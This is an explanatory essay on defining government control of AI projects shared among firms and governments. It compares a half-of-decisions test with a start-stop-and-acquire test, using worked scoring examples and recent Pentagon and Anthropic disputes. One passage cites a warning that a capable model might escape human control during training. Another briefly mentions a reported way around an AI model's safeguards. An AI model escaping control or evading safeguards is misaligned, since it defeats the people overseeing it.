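# How to define government control of an AI project shared among several actors

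## What is shared, and why control needs a definition

Government control of an artificial intelligence (AI) project is a state's power to decide how an AI system is built and what happens to it afterwards. People who work on AI policy disagree about how likely such control is, partly because they mean different things by "control". At one end of the range, private firms build the systems with little oversight, which was the usual arrangement in 2025. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) examines the other end, where the US government directly controls the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system that matches or exceeds people in every kind of mental work). Shared projects fall between the two, with at least two separate actors holding some of the decisions, money, staff or results. AI researchers also use "control" for the technical problem of keeping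 a system obedient, but here it means the power that people and institutions have over a project.

Suppose an American firm trains a large model with US government money, using computing power that Canada supplies from a data centre on Canadian soil. The contract gives the US government a copy of the model weights, which are the numbers the model learned in training. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. A reasonable person could say that any of the three controls this project, because the US government pays for it and receives the weights, the firm employs nearly everyone who knows how to do the work, and Canada could switch off the machines at any time.

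### The decisions inside a project

The question is hard partly because "the project" bundles together a number of decisions, and nothing forces the same actor to hold them all. In the invented case they might fall out like this:

| Decision | What it settles | Who holds it in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Funding | Whether the money keeps coming | The US government |
| Start of training | When a training run begins, and on what design | The firm, once Canada makes the machines available |
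| Stopping | Whether a run ends early | The firm or Canada at once; the US government slowly, by withholding money |
| Intended behaviour | What the model should do and what it should refuse | The firm |
| Security | Who guards the weights against theft | The firm for staff and software, Canada for the building |
| Access to weights | Who has a copy | The firm and the US government |
| Deployment | How to put the finished model to use, inside the organisation or outside it | The firm and the US government, each for its own copy |
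| Transfer to others | Whether an ally or a customer may have a copy | Unclear, unless the contract covers it |

Intended behaviour may matter a great deal, though most lists of this kind leave it out. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* points out that the first project to build AGI would have to choose a constitution or specification, a written account of how the system should behave. On Forethought's account, the obvious arrangement is to give the project's governing board the final say on that document. A government with a majority on the board could then decide how the system should behave, a power more valuable than its share of the budget suggests.

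Control is similarly scattered in real dealings between governments and AI companies. In July 2025 the Pentagon let the AI company Anthropic put its Claude model on classified government networks. As Fried recounts in an essay for the Hudson Institute, the Pentagon accepted Anthropic's restrictions on fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. In early 2026 the Pentagon asked for unrestricted use for any lawful military purpose, and Anthropic refused. So the Pentagon had access to the model, but Anthropic still had some say over how the Pentagon used it.

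A party outside the contract can also hold some control. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (2026) cites public reporting that Amazon's cloud business alerted US officials to a possible way around the safeguards on another Anthropic model. The essay suggests that authority over releases may end up divided among AI companies, cloud providers and governments. It also argues that the word "nationalization" hides the important questions of who has custody of a system, who may release it, who gets access and who has the final decision. That seems right, but it makes control harder to define, because a single word has to summarise the answers to several questions, and each answer may be a different actor.

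### Three forms of sharing

Sharing takes three main forms. A government may work with one firm, through a contract or by compulsion. It may coordinate a consortium of several firms. Or several governments may run a project together, with or without firms doing the work. The Canadian example combines a one-firm contract with a partnership between states, and actual projects may well combine forms too.

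The form of sharing matters because it changes what each party can threaten to do. A government that depends on one firm has nobody else to turn to if that firm refuses. With several firms, it can shift work from one to another, provided more than one is capable of it. When several governments share a project, there may be no authority above them, so the outcome depends on the voting rule they agreed on and on who owns the buildings.

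The number of laboratories in a project is also separate from who owns each one. Anderson-Samways and Delaney (2025), in *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*, count any government-led project with two or more laboratories as a consortium. Such a project could combine a government laboratory, a nationalised one and a private one under contract.

### Ownership, regulation, influence and control

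In ordinary speech, people often conflate several relations between a government and a project. One is ownership, a legal claim on a company or its assets. The US government has taken a stake in the chipmaker Intel, and according to The Cairo Review, President Trump showed interest in June 2026 in public stakes in leading AI companies. A stake brings money and perhaps votes, but whether it brings any say over a training run depends on the terms.

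Regulation sets rules that firms must follow, usually without anyone from the government taking part in the work. If every developer must report its safety tests, officials learn a good deal about a project, but the same people still make its decisions.

Influence is the ability to get one's way without the power to insist on it. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that in the summer of 2026 the US government asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. A firm can, at least formally, refuse such a request. It can also decline to use the voluntary process, offered by an executive order that June, for showing the government its models up to 30 days before release. The Cairo Review calls this state access without formal state control, but adds that several AI executives now reportedly believe they are expected to provide early access.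 If no firm dares refuse a request, the government has something closer to control in practice, even though it legally has only influence.

Control, in the plain sense, is the ability to decide something and make sure the decision holds. Distinguishing it from ownership, regulation and influence is only a starting point. Some people hold that ownership is control, and others that enough regulation and influence add up to it, so anyone defining control has to take a side.

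### Directing power and blocking power

The ability to settle a decision comes in two kinds. Directing power is the ability to make something happen in a project, such as a training run or a model release. Blocking power is the ability to prevent something without being able to order an alternative. The sociologist James Coleman similarly separated the power to initiate action from the power to prevent it in his analysis of voting in legislatures, *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act* (1968).

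*The use of Coleman's power indices* (Leech 2002) describes how to measure a member's power to prevent action and its power to initiate action. Both measures consider every combination of yes and no votes that the members of a body could cast. The power to prevent action is the share of successful combinations that would fail if the member changed its vote from yes to no. The power to initiate action is the share of failed combinations that would succeed if the member changed its vote from no to yes.

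If the firm, the United States and Canada each have one vote on a board that requires unanimity, there are eight possible combinations of votes, and only three yeses lead to action. Any member can block that outcome by voting no, so each has a power to prevent of 1, the maximum. Each member can reverse only one of the seven failed combinations by changing its own vote, the one where both others have voted yes, so its power to initiate is 1/7. Under simple majority, both numbers are 1/2 for every member.

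The two powers are equal under majority rule and diverge as the rule gets stricter. Leech concludes that a complete veto does not make its holder a dictator, and cites the International Monetary Fund as a prominent example. Its voting system guarantees the United States a veto over certain important decisions but does not ensure that American proposals pass. The calculation is based only on the voting rules. It treats every combination of votes as equally likely and leaves out which members depend on others for money.

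The two powers also exist in law, outside voting bodies. Title I of the Defense Production Act is an example of directing power, because it lets the US president compel a company to put an existing government contract ahead of its other work. Anderson-Samways and Delaney name it as one instrument the government could use to force a firm to develop an advanced system.

The US government demonstrated blocking power on the afternoon of 12 June 2026, when it ordered Anthropic to suspend all access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, by any foreign national, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had to switch both models off for every customer to comply. A US official confirmed that the letter came from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos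 Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The government owned neither model. By Anthropic's account, the order cut off access but did not require the company to build or hand over anything.

What happened next somewhat blurs the line between the power to refuse and the power to direct. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that the government first let Mythos 5 return for a group of organisations it had approved, and lifted the controls on Fable 5 after 18 days. By then Anthropic had agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. An actor that can refuse approval, and set conditions for granting it, may get a fair amount of what the power to direct would have given it, depending on how badly the other side needs the approval.

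### Why forecasters need a written rule

Forecasters need a more precise definition of control than people use in conversation, because a forecast question eventually has to resolve yes or no. The written rules for deciding the answer are called resolution criteria. Without them, two people can give the same probability while predicting different events, and both can later claim to have been right.

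Anderson-Samways and Delaney faced this problem when they asked six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy whether a government-led project would build and acquire the first AIR-10. That is their name for an AI system that makes leading teams' research on AI algorithms ten times faster. They considered other definitions of a government-led project but dropped them, because some were too vague and others treated government leadership as a matter of degree, which would have made it difficult to ask for a probability. However, a yes-or-no rule divides a continuum in two, so cases on either side of the dividing line can be more similar than the rule suggests.

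Much of such a rule deals with awkward cases. Anderson-Samways and Delaney describe a test for AIR-10 in which some research teams work for ten weeks without recent AI, others work for one week with the candidate system, and judges compare the results without knowing which team produced them. They accept that nobody may ever run the test, in which case a panel of experts would decide. They also had to distinguish willing contractors from compelled ones. A project counts as contracted if the firm signed the original contract willingly, even if the government later forces the firm to give that contract priority. Pressure to sign does not by itself count as compulsion.

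Another of their rules closely fits the Canadian example. It counts a system as developed in the United States if the main decision-makers are American or an American entity owns the resulting intellectual property, even if the data centres are abroad and the money comes from several countries. The invented project would meet this test, but the rule only determines where a system comes from. Determining who controls it requires a separate rule.

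Forecasters also need a definition of control when they use past cases. They start with a reference class, a set of past cases they think resemble the one they want to forecast, such as earlier technologies with both civilian and military uses. The base rate is the share of those cases that had the outcome of interest, here government control. To calculate it, forecasters must classify each case as government-controlled or not, and the result is meaningless unless they apply the same definition to every case.

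In a hypothetical reference class of ten technologies, the government ordered the work and took the product in three cases. In another four, a private firm did everything and the government could only forbid the sale. In the last three, the government had no role. The base rate of government control is 30% if control requires the power to direct the work, and 70% if a veto is enough. Both figures are accurate, but a forecaster would be wrong to start from the 70% on a question that resolves yes only if the government orders the work. Anderson-Samways and Delaney guard against this error by coding 35 past American innovations with the same definition they gave their participants.

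### What depends on the answer

Apart from forecasting, at least three practical matters depend on who controls a project, and they do not all depend on the same part of it.

If a training run starts to look dangerous, someone has to be able to stop it. In the Canadian example, the firm and Canada can stop it within minutes, while the US government, which might look like the senior partner, would have to cut off funds and wait.

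The risk of misuse depends more on who holds the model's weights than on who has the most say in decisions. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can misuse the model without the board's approval. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* warns that companies with superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, could launch cyberattacks or develop new weapons to seize power. Officials with their own copy would have similar means.

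Who controls a project also affects whom a safety policy should address. The seven safety features in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* are meant for a project that the US government runs directly. An agency that only buys a model from a firm would have no power to carry out some of that advice. Anderson-Samways and Delaney observe that policy researchers already make implicit bets about whom to address when they write recommendations for a government-led project.

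A definition that serves one of these purposes may therefore serve another badly. Four definitions are in use. Under the first, a government controls a project if it can make at least half of the important decisions about development and deployment. The second is stricter about which decisions count. The government must decide when development starts and stops, and must also receive the finished model to use as it sees fit. The third defines control by ownership and formal rights, so whoever holds the shares, board seats or contractual powers has control. Under the fourth, control is a matter of degree, and a government can gain a great deal of it through many separate policy measures without owning anything.

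## First view: the government takes at least half of the important decisions

The test of whether the government takes at least half of the important decisions comes from *Will the US Government Control the First AGI?*, a forecasting attempt published in September 2024. Luise, who posts on the Effective Altruism Forum under that name alone, published it while on the Pivotal Research Fellowship. Luise needed a definition of control to count how often the US government had controlled important innovations in the past. Luise's count was about 28% of the time.

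By Luise's definition, the US government controls a project if it can take "at least 50% of important development and deployment decisions" immediately before the first successful development and deployment of AGI. Luise offers this as a rough definition, and several of its words are ambiguous.

### What the wording covers

The definition covers decisions the government is able to make, even if it never makes them. Anderson-Samways and Delaney describe a hypothetical case in *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* in which the White House receives a daily report on a leading company's training run, and the President can force the run to stop over safety or security worries but never does. Under Luise's wording, the government holds the decision to stop the run throughout. This seems right, because a firm that expects officials to overrule it will often comply beforehand, and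 counting only actual interventions would miss that influence.

A sensible reading of "ability" is that the government can take a decision under the laws and contracts in force at the time, without needing new ones. In a looser sense, the US government can already take every decision, because Congress could pass a law taking over every AI company in the country. Luise cannot mean this, because the definition explicitly excludes the regulatory control that the government held in 2024.

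Luise does not list the important decisions. The word "important" presumably excludes trivial decisions, and perhaps routine technical ones. Anderson-Samways and Delaney do not require the government to take part in day-to-day training choices, such as which datasets to use, and it would be natural to exclude those here too. People could still disagree widely about which of the remaining decisions are important.

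The definition covers both development and deployment, which makes sense because, as Anderson-Samways and Delaney point out, AI can cause harm at either stage. But the most natural reading of Luise's phrase counts both kinds of decision together. A government could then meet the definition by making every deployment decision and no development decisions, if deployment decisions were at least half of the total. In practice, development tends to involve more decisions (starting, stopping, design, intended behaviour, security), so a simple count favours whoever runs development.

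The time window matters most when control changes hands. A government that paid for early research and then lost interest does not count, while a government that takes over a private project midway may. If "immediately" means the last few days, the second government easily meets the definition, even though the firm chose the design and the intended behaviour months earlier. Anderson-Samways and Delaney's definition of a "project" would help here. Their project begins with the training run and continues through later improvements until the system reaches the capability in question. If developers no longer train AI in discrete runs by then, the project is the final concerted effort that produces the system. One could use this window, extend it to the first deployment, and credit each decision to whoever controlled it at the time, so that a government that took over later would get no credit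 for the design.

Luise explicitly counts joint projects with private firms or other countries, as long as the US government holds at least half of the decision-making power. The government does not need sole rights to the intellectual property. Requiring them would exclude a good deal of contracted work, including projects an agency might direct closely, because contractors often keep rights in what they invent. Luise quotes an account of US contracting rules under which a contractor may patent an invention, while the government keeps at least a permanent licence to use it for government purposes.

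### The case for counting decisions

The test's main attraction is that it applies in the same way to every form of sharing, whether a contract with one firm, a consortium of several, or a partnership between states, so a forecaster can use it without knowing which form will come about. This is useful because some plausible arrangements have no standard legal name. Anderson-Samways and Delaney cite a scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, *AI 2027*, in which the US government enters a close partnership with the leading American developer and gains control over key training and deployment decisions. Applying the test here only requires counting how many of the important decisions moved to the government, not deciding whether the arrangement is a contract or a takeover.

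The test also depends on who actually makes the decisions, whatever the project's legal form. The US Department of Energy owns Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, but a private-sector partner operates it, whereas the Navy both owns and operates the Naval Research Laboratory. Anderson-Samways and Delaney class both as government laboratories. If each built an AI system, applying the half-of-decisions test would require finding out who actually made the important decisions at Livermore, and the answer might differ from that for the Navy's laboratory.

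A further advantage is that the test yields a yes or a no, which a forecast question needs, while tolerating some gaps. A government that runs nearly everything does not lose control because the firm picks the release date. And the same measure works for every partner, so one can compare the government's position with the firm's. (Luise's own historical data are less strict than this suggests, and code some innovations as partly government-controlled.)

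### The test as a formula

Luise leaves the test in words, but it is easy to write down. Number the important decisions from 1 to n. Give each decision i a weight wᵢ for its importance, with the weights adding up to 1, and let gᵢ be the government's share of that decision, from 0 (no say) to 1 (it decides alone). The government's score is

S = w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + wₙgₙ

and the government controls the project if S is at least 0.5. If all the weights are equal and every decision belongs wholly to one party, this is just the fraction of decisions that the government holds.

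Suppose the US government shares a project with one firm, and there are five important decisions. The firm alone decides when a training run starts and how the model should behave. The government alone decides whether a run ends early. They divide security equally, with the firm vetting staff and a government agency defending the weights against foreign spies. Firms may well invite governments into this kind of role, because keeping model weights from determined states may be impossible without government help, according to a RAND report cited in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*. The government decides everything about deployment except some uses inside the firm, so its share of that decision is 0.8.

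| Decision | Government's share | Equal weight | Adds to score | Heavier weight on stopping and deployment | Adds to score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 0 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Stopping | 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Intended behaviour | 0 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Security | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Deployment | 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| **Total** | | 1 | **0.46: no** | 1 | **0.68: yes** |

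With equal weights the government falls just short of half, and with more weight on stopping and deployment it passes comfortably. A smaller shift than the one in the table is enough to change the answer. If stopping and deployment have equal weights and the other three decisions split the rest equally, the answer changes once stopping and deployment each pass about 0.23, up from 0.20, and two careful people could easily differ by that much.

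### Who sets the weights?

Whoever chooses the weights can usually decide whether the government counts as controlling the project, because the score is a weighted average of the government's shares and can fall anywhere between the smallest share and the largest. The exceptions are when the government has at least half of every decision or less than half of every decision, since no choice of weights then changes the result.

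Equal weights are not neutral, because the score depends on how one divides up the decisions. Suppose someone splits stopping into two entries, stopping for safety reasons and stopping to save money, and the government holds both. With six equally weighted decisions, the government's score rises from 0.46 to 0.55. It now counts as controlling the project, although nothing in the project has changed. Assigning weights to broad categories first, and then dividing each category's weight among its parts, avoids this problem because splitting an entry no longer changes its total weight.

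It is probably best to have a panel set the weights before anyone looks at a particular project. The panel would need to know what the definition is for. Stopping deserves a large weight if the worry is a dangerous training run, while deployment deserves more if the worry is officials misusing a finished model. It would also help to report a range of scores. In the example, if each decision must weigh between 0.10 and 0.35, the government's score can be anywhere from 0.23 to 0.68, so whether it has control depends on the weights. To resolve a forecast question, one could use the panel's median weights and accept that the result is close.

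Another option is to count only a few named decisions. Anderson-Samways and Delaney take a similar approach to a narrower question, whether the military and intelligence agencies or a civilian department would have "primary control" of a government-led project. They assign primary control to the organisation that takes most of the decisions about whether and when to start or stop development, and whether and how to deploy the result. In their example, the Department of Energy supplies specialised computing power or data, but the Department of Defense has primary control because defence officials take most of these decisions. Because this definition counts the decisions an organisation takes rather than those it could take, it is easier to check afterwards than Luise's.

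In the worked example, a short list of this kind, with equal weights on starting, stopping and deployment, gives the government a score of 0.6, which meets the requirement of at least half. However, the list gives no weight to intended behaviour or security. That may be acceptable when choosing between two government agencies, as the list was meant to do, but it is harder to accept when the other partner is a firm that writes the model's instructions.

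### Two partners with exactly half each

Because the threshold is "at least" 50%, if two partners each take exactly half of the important decisions, both control the project. Such ties are likely to arise, because partners in a joint venture often choose equality deliberately, and people who assign weights to decisions by hand tend to pick round numbers.

Whether joint control is a problem depends on the definition's purpose. Joint control is not contradictory, and Luise counts innovations under "sole or joint" US control together. But it makes forecasting awkward, because the probabilities for all possible controllers can add up to more than 100%. If a forecaster gives a 10% chance to an equal project between the United States and Britain, that 10% counts toward both the probability that the US government controls the first AGI and the probability that the British government does.

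Requiring more than half of the important decisions would guarantee at most one controller. But an equal partnership would then have no controller, which seems a strange way to describe a project that two governments run together. It seems better to say that a partner with more than half has sole control, partners with exactly half have joint control, and a partner with less than half does not have control. Anyone writing a forecast question can then say whether joint control counts as a yes.

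Some projects have no controller even with the lower threshold. If we weight the eight decisions in the earlier project with the Canadian data centre equally, and divide each one equally among the parties that share it, the US government scores 0.25, Canada 0.19 and the firm 0.44. The remaining 0.12 or so is the unsettled decision on transferring the model to others. The firm would have 0.56 and control the project if it got that decision, but no party would reach half if the US government got it.

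Three governments with equal shares would produce a similar result, since each has only a third. It would be misleading to conclude that the project is free of government control. The repair is to state whose shares one is adding together. Anderson-Samways and Delaney already do this within one country, by counting any set of federal agencies, together with Congress and the President, as the US government. For a question about governments in general, or about a group of allies, one would add their shares in the same way. (A share of the decisions is not the same as a share of the votes on a board, which can be a poor guide to who decides.)

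### Decisions that need both partners' consent

So far, each decision has been made by one partner or could be divided into parts. Suppose instead that the project can start a training run or release a model only if the government and the firm both sign off. What share of these decisions does the government take?

When a decision needs both the government's and the firm's approval, the natural compromise is to count it as half for each. Counting it as 1 for each would make the shares in a single decision add up to 2, while a literal reading of "ability to take" suggests 0 for each, since neither can go ahead alone. But if every decision in the project needs both approvals, each partner scores exactly 0.5, so both control the project under this definition, even though neither can make anything happen without the other.

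Half-shares have a more serious consequence for regulation. If a licensing regime required a regulator to approve all five decisions in the table before the firm could act on them, the regulator would get half of each, score 0.5, and so control every project it licensed. Yet few people would say that a drug regulator controls a drug company's research because it must approve trials and sales. Luise excludes the regulation that existed in 2024, but leaves open how much further regulation could go before it counted as control.

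The trouble is that a single number combines directing power with blocking power. A partner whose consent is necessary has all of the blocking power over a decision and none of the directing power. It therefore makes sense to calculate two scores with the same weights:

- Directing score: the weighted share of decisions in which the government can make something happen over its partner's objection.
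- Blocking score: the weighted share in which it can prevent something from happening.

If two partners divide the decisions evenly and each decides its own half alone, each has directing and blocking scores of 0.5. If every decision needs both partners' approval, each has a directing score of 0 and a blocking score of 1. The original formula treats these two projects as identical, although only the first can keep making decisions when the partners disagree.

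One would then apply the 50% threshold to the directing score and report the blocking score next to it. The licensing regulator no longer passes, however many approvals the law requires. The US government's June 2026 order to Anthropic does not make the government pass either, because the order only blocked access.

This repair has two problems. First, if the US government and a partner must agree on everything, neither of them controls the project under the directing score, though Luise would probably want to count this as joint control. A separate category of "control by mutual consent" would preserve that information but add another answer to keep track of. Second, the government can bargain over its approval. If the firm cannot do without that approval, the government should get some directing credit for the conditions it can attach, and how much is a matter of judgement.

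### When one decision matters more than the rest

A weighted sum allows many small powers to make up for the lack of a large one. Suppose a project has ten decisions. Nine are fairly minor, such as staff vetting, site inspections and the schedule of progress reports, and each has a weight of 0.06. The tenth, how the finished model should behave, has a weight of 0.46. If the government holds the nine and the firm holds the tenth, the government scores 0.54 and counts as controlling the project, even though the panel gave the tenth decision more than seven times the weight of any other.

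The model's intended behaviour is a realistic candidate for such a decision. Forethought argues that in the obvious arrangement, the governing board would have authority over cases where the model's written constitution is unclear, and over any change to the constitution. Whoever has that authority can revisit earlier choices about the model as often as they like. The weights ordinary people would assign may not capture this, because the power to change the rules affects the value of all the powers that depend on them.

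A formal list of decisions can give a misleading score. Assigning each share according to who would prevail in a disagreement, after both sides had used all their other powers, would correct many of these cases if done properly. For example, if the firm writes the constitution but the government can dismiss the managers who write it and appoint its own, the government has most of that decision. If the firm can rewrite the reporting schedule whenever it wants, the government's share of that decision gives it little control.

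It does not help when the firm really has the final word on the decision that matters. Giving that decision a weight above 0.5 would make it outweigh all the others combined, so the result would depend only on who holds it. A better fix is to add a floor, so that the government must score at least 0.5 overall and also hold at least half of each decision on a short list of essential ones. In the ten-decision project, a floor on the decision about intended behaviour changes the answer on government control from yes to no.

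People would still disagree about which decisions belong on the list. In the earlier five-decision example with the heavier weights, the government meets a floor that covers stopping and deployment but fails one that covers intended behaviour. Still, agreeing on two or three decisions should be easier than agreeing on a weight for every decision. A floor would also remove some of the tolerance that made the half-of-decisions test attractive, since a government could control nearly all of a project and still fail because it lacked one decision on the list.

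## Second view: the government starts and stops development and receives the system

A definition can also consist entirely of a short list of essential decisions. Bill Anderson-Samways and Oscar Delaney take roughly this approach in *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* (Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, 2025). On their definition, the US government leads a project only if it decides whether and when to start and stop developing the model, and also acquires the final model and so decides whether and how to deploy it.

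The government must meet both conditions, and extra power over one does not make up for failing the other. If an agency directed every detail of the training but the firm kept the only copy of the model, the project would not be government-led. In the Canadian example, the US government probably meets the acquisition condition because it gets a copy of the weights, but it fails the start-stop condition because it has no authority over when a run starts or stops.

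### What counts as deciding

The government needs official authority over when training starts and stops, and the firm can do everything else, including the training itself. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* describes how this authority could work inside a government project. The President could order any training run to stop. Because the data centre would be cut off from outside networks for security, a designated member of the project would have to carry out the order, instead of a remote switch. A board with legal powers from Congress would have to approve each large model trained at a new level of computing power.

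These powers belong to different bodies, but Anderson-Samways and Delaney treat all of those bodies as parts of one government. They also don't require every part of the government to have access to the model, so one agency could hold authority over training while another received the result.

The government also doesn't have to be the only party able to stop a run. The same safety proposal would let even junior technical staff halt training immediately if they saw an imminent danger, but the board would ultimately decide whether to resume. Control of the stop decision seems to depend on who has the final say, so the government could keep it even if an engineer could interrupt a run for an hour.

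President Biden's 2023 executive order, revoked in January 2025, required companies to notify the government before training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and to share the results of certain safety tests. The order would not have met the start-stop condition, because a duty to report does not let officials halt training.

### What counts as receiving

A contractor may keep a copy of the finished model, but Anderson-Samways and Delaney require that the government be able to deploy its own copy as it sees fit. Regulating how the contractor deploys its copy is not enough. Access through the contractor's cloud service would presumably not be enough either, since the contractor could withdraw it.

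This makes the acquisition condition weaker than it sounds. A government with its own copy has directing power over how that copy is used, but it may have no blocking power over the firm's release of the other copy. Acquisition should therefore give little reassurance to someone who is mainly worried about a dangerous public release.

It is also unclear how much freedom "as it sees fit" requires. In July 2025, the Department of Defense signed contracts of up to $200 million each with Anthropic and three other American AI companies, according to Harris and Cho in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. Anthropic's exceptions for weapons and surveillance led to a long dispute, and the department labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Court rulings on the designations were mixed, but one of them still allows the department to remove Anthropic's products from its systems. So the department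 could choose not to use the models, but it could not use them for everything it wanted while the exceptions stood.

Read strictly, a single exception of this kind is enough to fail the acquisition condition, even if the government can use the model for a thousand other things. That is probably too strict for an exception nobody cares about. But it seems right when the exception covers uses the government actually wants, because then the firm is making some of the deployment decisions. Limits that come from US law are different, since the government imposes those on itself. (The contracts would fail the test anyway unless they also gave the department authority over Anthropic's training runs, and nothing in Harris and Cho's account suggests that they did.)

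An AI system often has several parts, which different organisations may build. In that case, Anderson-Samways and Delaney look only at the most critical part, which at present is the foundation model, the large general-purpose model on which the rest of the system depends. If the government builds and acquires the foundation model and adds a commercial tool for checking code, the whole system counts as the government's. By the same rule, a defence agency that builds its own software around a firm's finished model should not count as having led the project, however much work it put into the software.

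The forecast question covers only an AIR-10 system first developed in the United States by the end of 2035. Either American decision-makers or American ownership of the intellectual property is enough to meet the U.S. requirement, so a system could qualify through ownership alone even if foreigners made most of the decisions. If the first AIR-10 meets neither requirement, the question lapses rather than resolving as no.

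### A president who can halt training, and a law that takes a copy

Anderson-Samways and Delaney give two hypothetical cases that fail their test. In one, mentioned earlier, the President can halt a company's training run but never does. That authority counts even though it is unused, but the project fails the test because the government never acquires the model.

In the other case, the government has no role during training and no authority over when training starts or stops, but a law requires companies to hand over a copy of any model with certain characteristics, such as military importance.

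According to Anderson-Samways and Delaney, a combination of the two cases could satisfy the definition. The President's power to halt training would meet the start-stop condition, and the law would meet the acquisition condition. The definition does not require both powers to come from the same contract or statute.

They say "could", and the combination might still fail in at least three ways. The President's power in the example is limited to safety and security concerns, so it may not amount to deciding whether and when training stops. The law covers only models with particular characteristics, and a system that is very good at AI research might not have them. The law might also restrict what the government can do with its copy.

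The example is also difficult because the President can stop a training run but cannot order one to start. Yet Anderson-Samways and Delaney fault the case only because the government does not acquire the system, which suggests that they consider the power to stop a run enough to meet the start-stop condition. If so, a government could lead a project just by being able to block training and receiving a copy of the model at the end. Any firm that trained a qualifying model under laws granting the US government both powers would be running a US-government-led project, even if no official had ever asked for the model.

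The definition's wording, however, supports a stricter reading, because "decides whether and when to start" most naturally means that the government can make a training run happen. On this reading, combining the two cases would not be enough. In the five-decision example from the previous view, the government alone could stop a run and the firm alone could start one. If the government also received its own copy, the project would be government-led on the lenient reading but not on the strict one.

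The choice between these readings matters less while companies are eager to build advanced AI. Two participants in Anderson-Samways and Delaney's workshop thought this eagerness would make legal compulsion unnecessary. A government gains little from the power to order a start if several firms are about to start anyway, while the power to stop them is valuable. The choice would matter a great deal if firms became reluctant, because a government that could only block development would then have no model to receive. It would be best to state the chosen reading in the resolution criteria.

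### The case for requiring both

Anderson-Samways and Delaney require both conditions because AI can cause harm during development or afterwards. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* warns that a sufficiently capable model might escape human control before its training is finished, and a government that only receives the final model would be too late to prevent that. The power to stop training, on its own, gives a government no say over what happens once the model exists.

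This is a good argument for caring about both stages, but a weaker one for combining them into a single yes-or-no question. A government could still misuse a powerful model that it receives after a private firm has trained it, but the project would not count as government-led, just as it would not if the government had no involvement at all.

Their other practical reason is that graded definitions are hard to forecast with. A participant can give a probability that the government leads a project, but "how government-led will it be?" needs a scale before anyone can answer with a number. This is only a reason to avoid scales, though, because one could ask two separate yes-or-no questions about whether the government will have start-stop authority and whether it will acquire the model. That would take more of the participants' time (the workshop lasted three hours), but it would show which half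 of the definition their forecasts depended on.

### Five forms of government-led project

Anderson-Samways and Delaney divide government-led projects into five forms. For this purpose, a project runs from the start of the training run until the system reaches the AIR-10 threshold.

| Form | Where the work happens | What puts a project in this category |
|---|---|---|
| Government-led consortium | Two or more laboratories, public or private | The government coordinates them in a centralised project, or merges them |
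| Government laboratory | One government laboratory throughout | An agency owns most of the laboratory, or officials form a majority of its managers or board |
| Nationalization | One private laboratory, then one government laboratory | The project moves partway through |
| Private contractor | One private laboratory throughout | The firm agrees to the contract voluntarily |
| Legal compulsion | One private laboratory throughout | The government uses a legal power to make the firm do the work |

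These labels apply only to projects that pass the start-stop-and-acquire test. A contract might result from competitive bidding on a detailed specification, or it might set up a partnership in which the government and the firm design and finance the system together. In both cases, the project is government-led only if the contract also gives the government the authority to start and stop development and a copy of the system it can use freely.

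"Nationalization" has an unusually broad meaning here. The government could take over the whole company, only the team and its resources, or only the weights of the unfinished model. If it took only the weights and finished the work in its own laboratory, the project would still be in this category even if the firm remained private.

The five forms are supposed to cover every government-led project without overlapping. Anderson-Samways and Delaney checked this by comparing each participant's overall probability with the sum of that participant's probabilities for the five forms. The two numbers matched for seven of the eleven participants, differed by one percentage point for three, and differed by eight points for one. Nobody suggested adding another form. This shows that nearly all the participants understood the list as complete, but it doesn't prove that they were right. For example,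 it is not obvious where to put a project that a government laboratory begins and a private firm finishes, unless two laboratories working one after the other count as a consortium.

A government can also be heavily involved without any of the five forms applying. Sebastien Laye's opinion piece *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (Washington Examiner, 2025) proposes a partnership modelled on the US programme to accelerate COVID-19 vaccines. The government would set benchmarks and tests for AIR-10, fund a few ambitious research projects, coordinate computing power and infrastructure, and protect the work from foreign spies. None of these roles would let officials start or stop a firm's training run or receive the finished model. To count as government control under this view, the partnership would need contracts that let officials do both.

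### Contract or compulsion?

The line between a contract and compulsion depends on whether the firm signed the original contract willingly. This became a practical issue in February 2026, when the Pentagon gave Anthropic an ultimatum. The Defense Production Act was prominent enough in the dispute that an Associated Press journalist wrote an explainer about it, Grantham-Philips's *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon's Anthropic ultimatum* (2026). Suppose a firm in that position signs a development contract because it expects a legal order if it refuses. By Anderson-Samways and Delaney's rule, this is still a contract, since the government has not yet used its power. But the firm might have signed the same terms under an order, and an outside observer would find it hard to tell how willing it was.

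The case is harder to label when the government uses the law against someone else. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* suggests that the Defense Production Act might let the government take up so much of the available computing power that no firm could train a frontier model outside the government's project. Whether the Act would allow this in practice is contested. If a firm then signed a contract to get computing power, either label could be defended, because the firm would have received no order, but the government would have used a legal power and left the firm little choice.

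The label does not affect whether the project is government-led, because both forms are on the list. It does affect other things, such as how likely staff are to stay. One workshop participant pointed out that employees who did not want to work for the government might leave for another company or a foreign competitor.

### A majority rule for agencies

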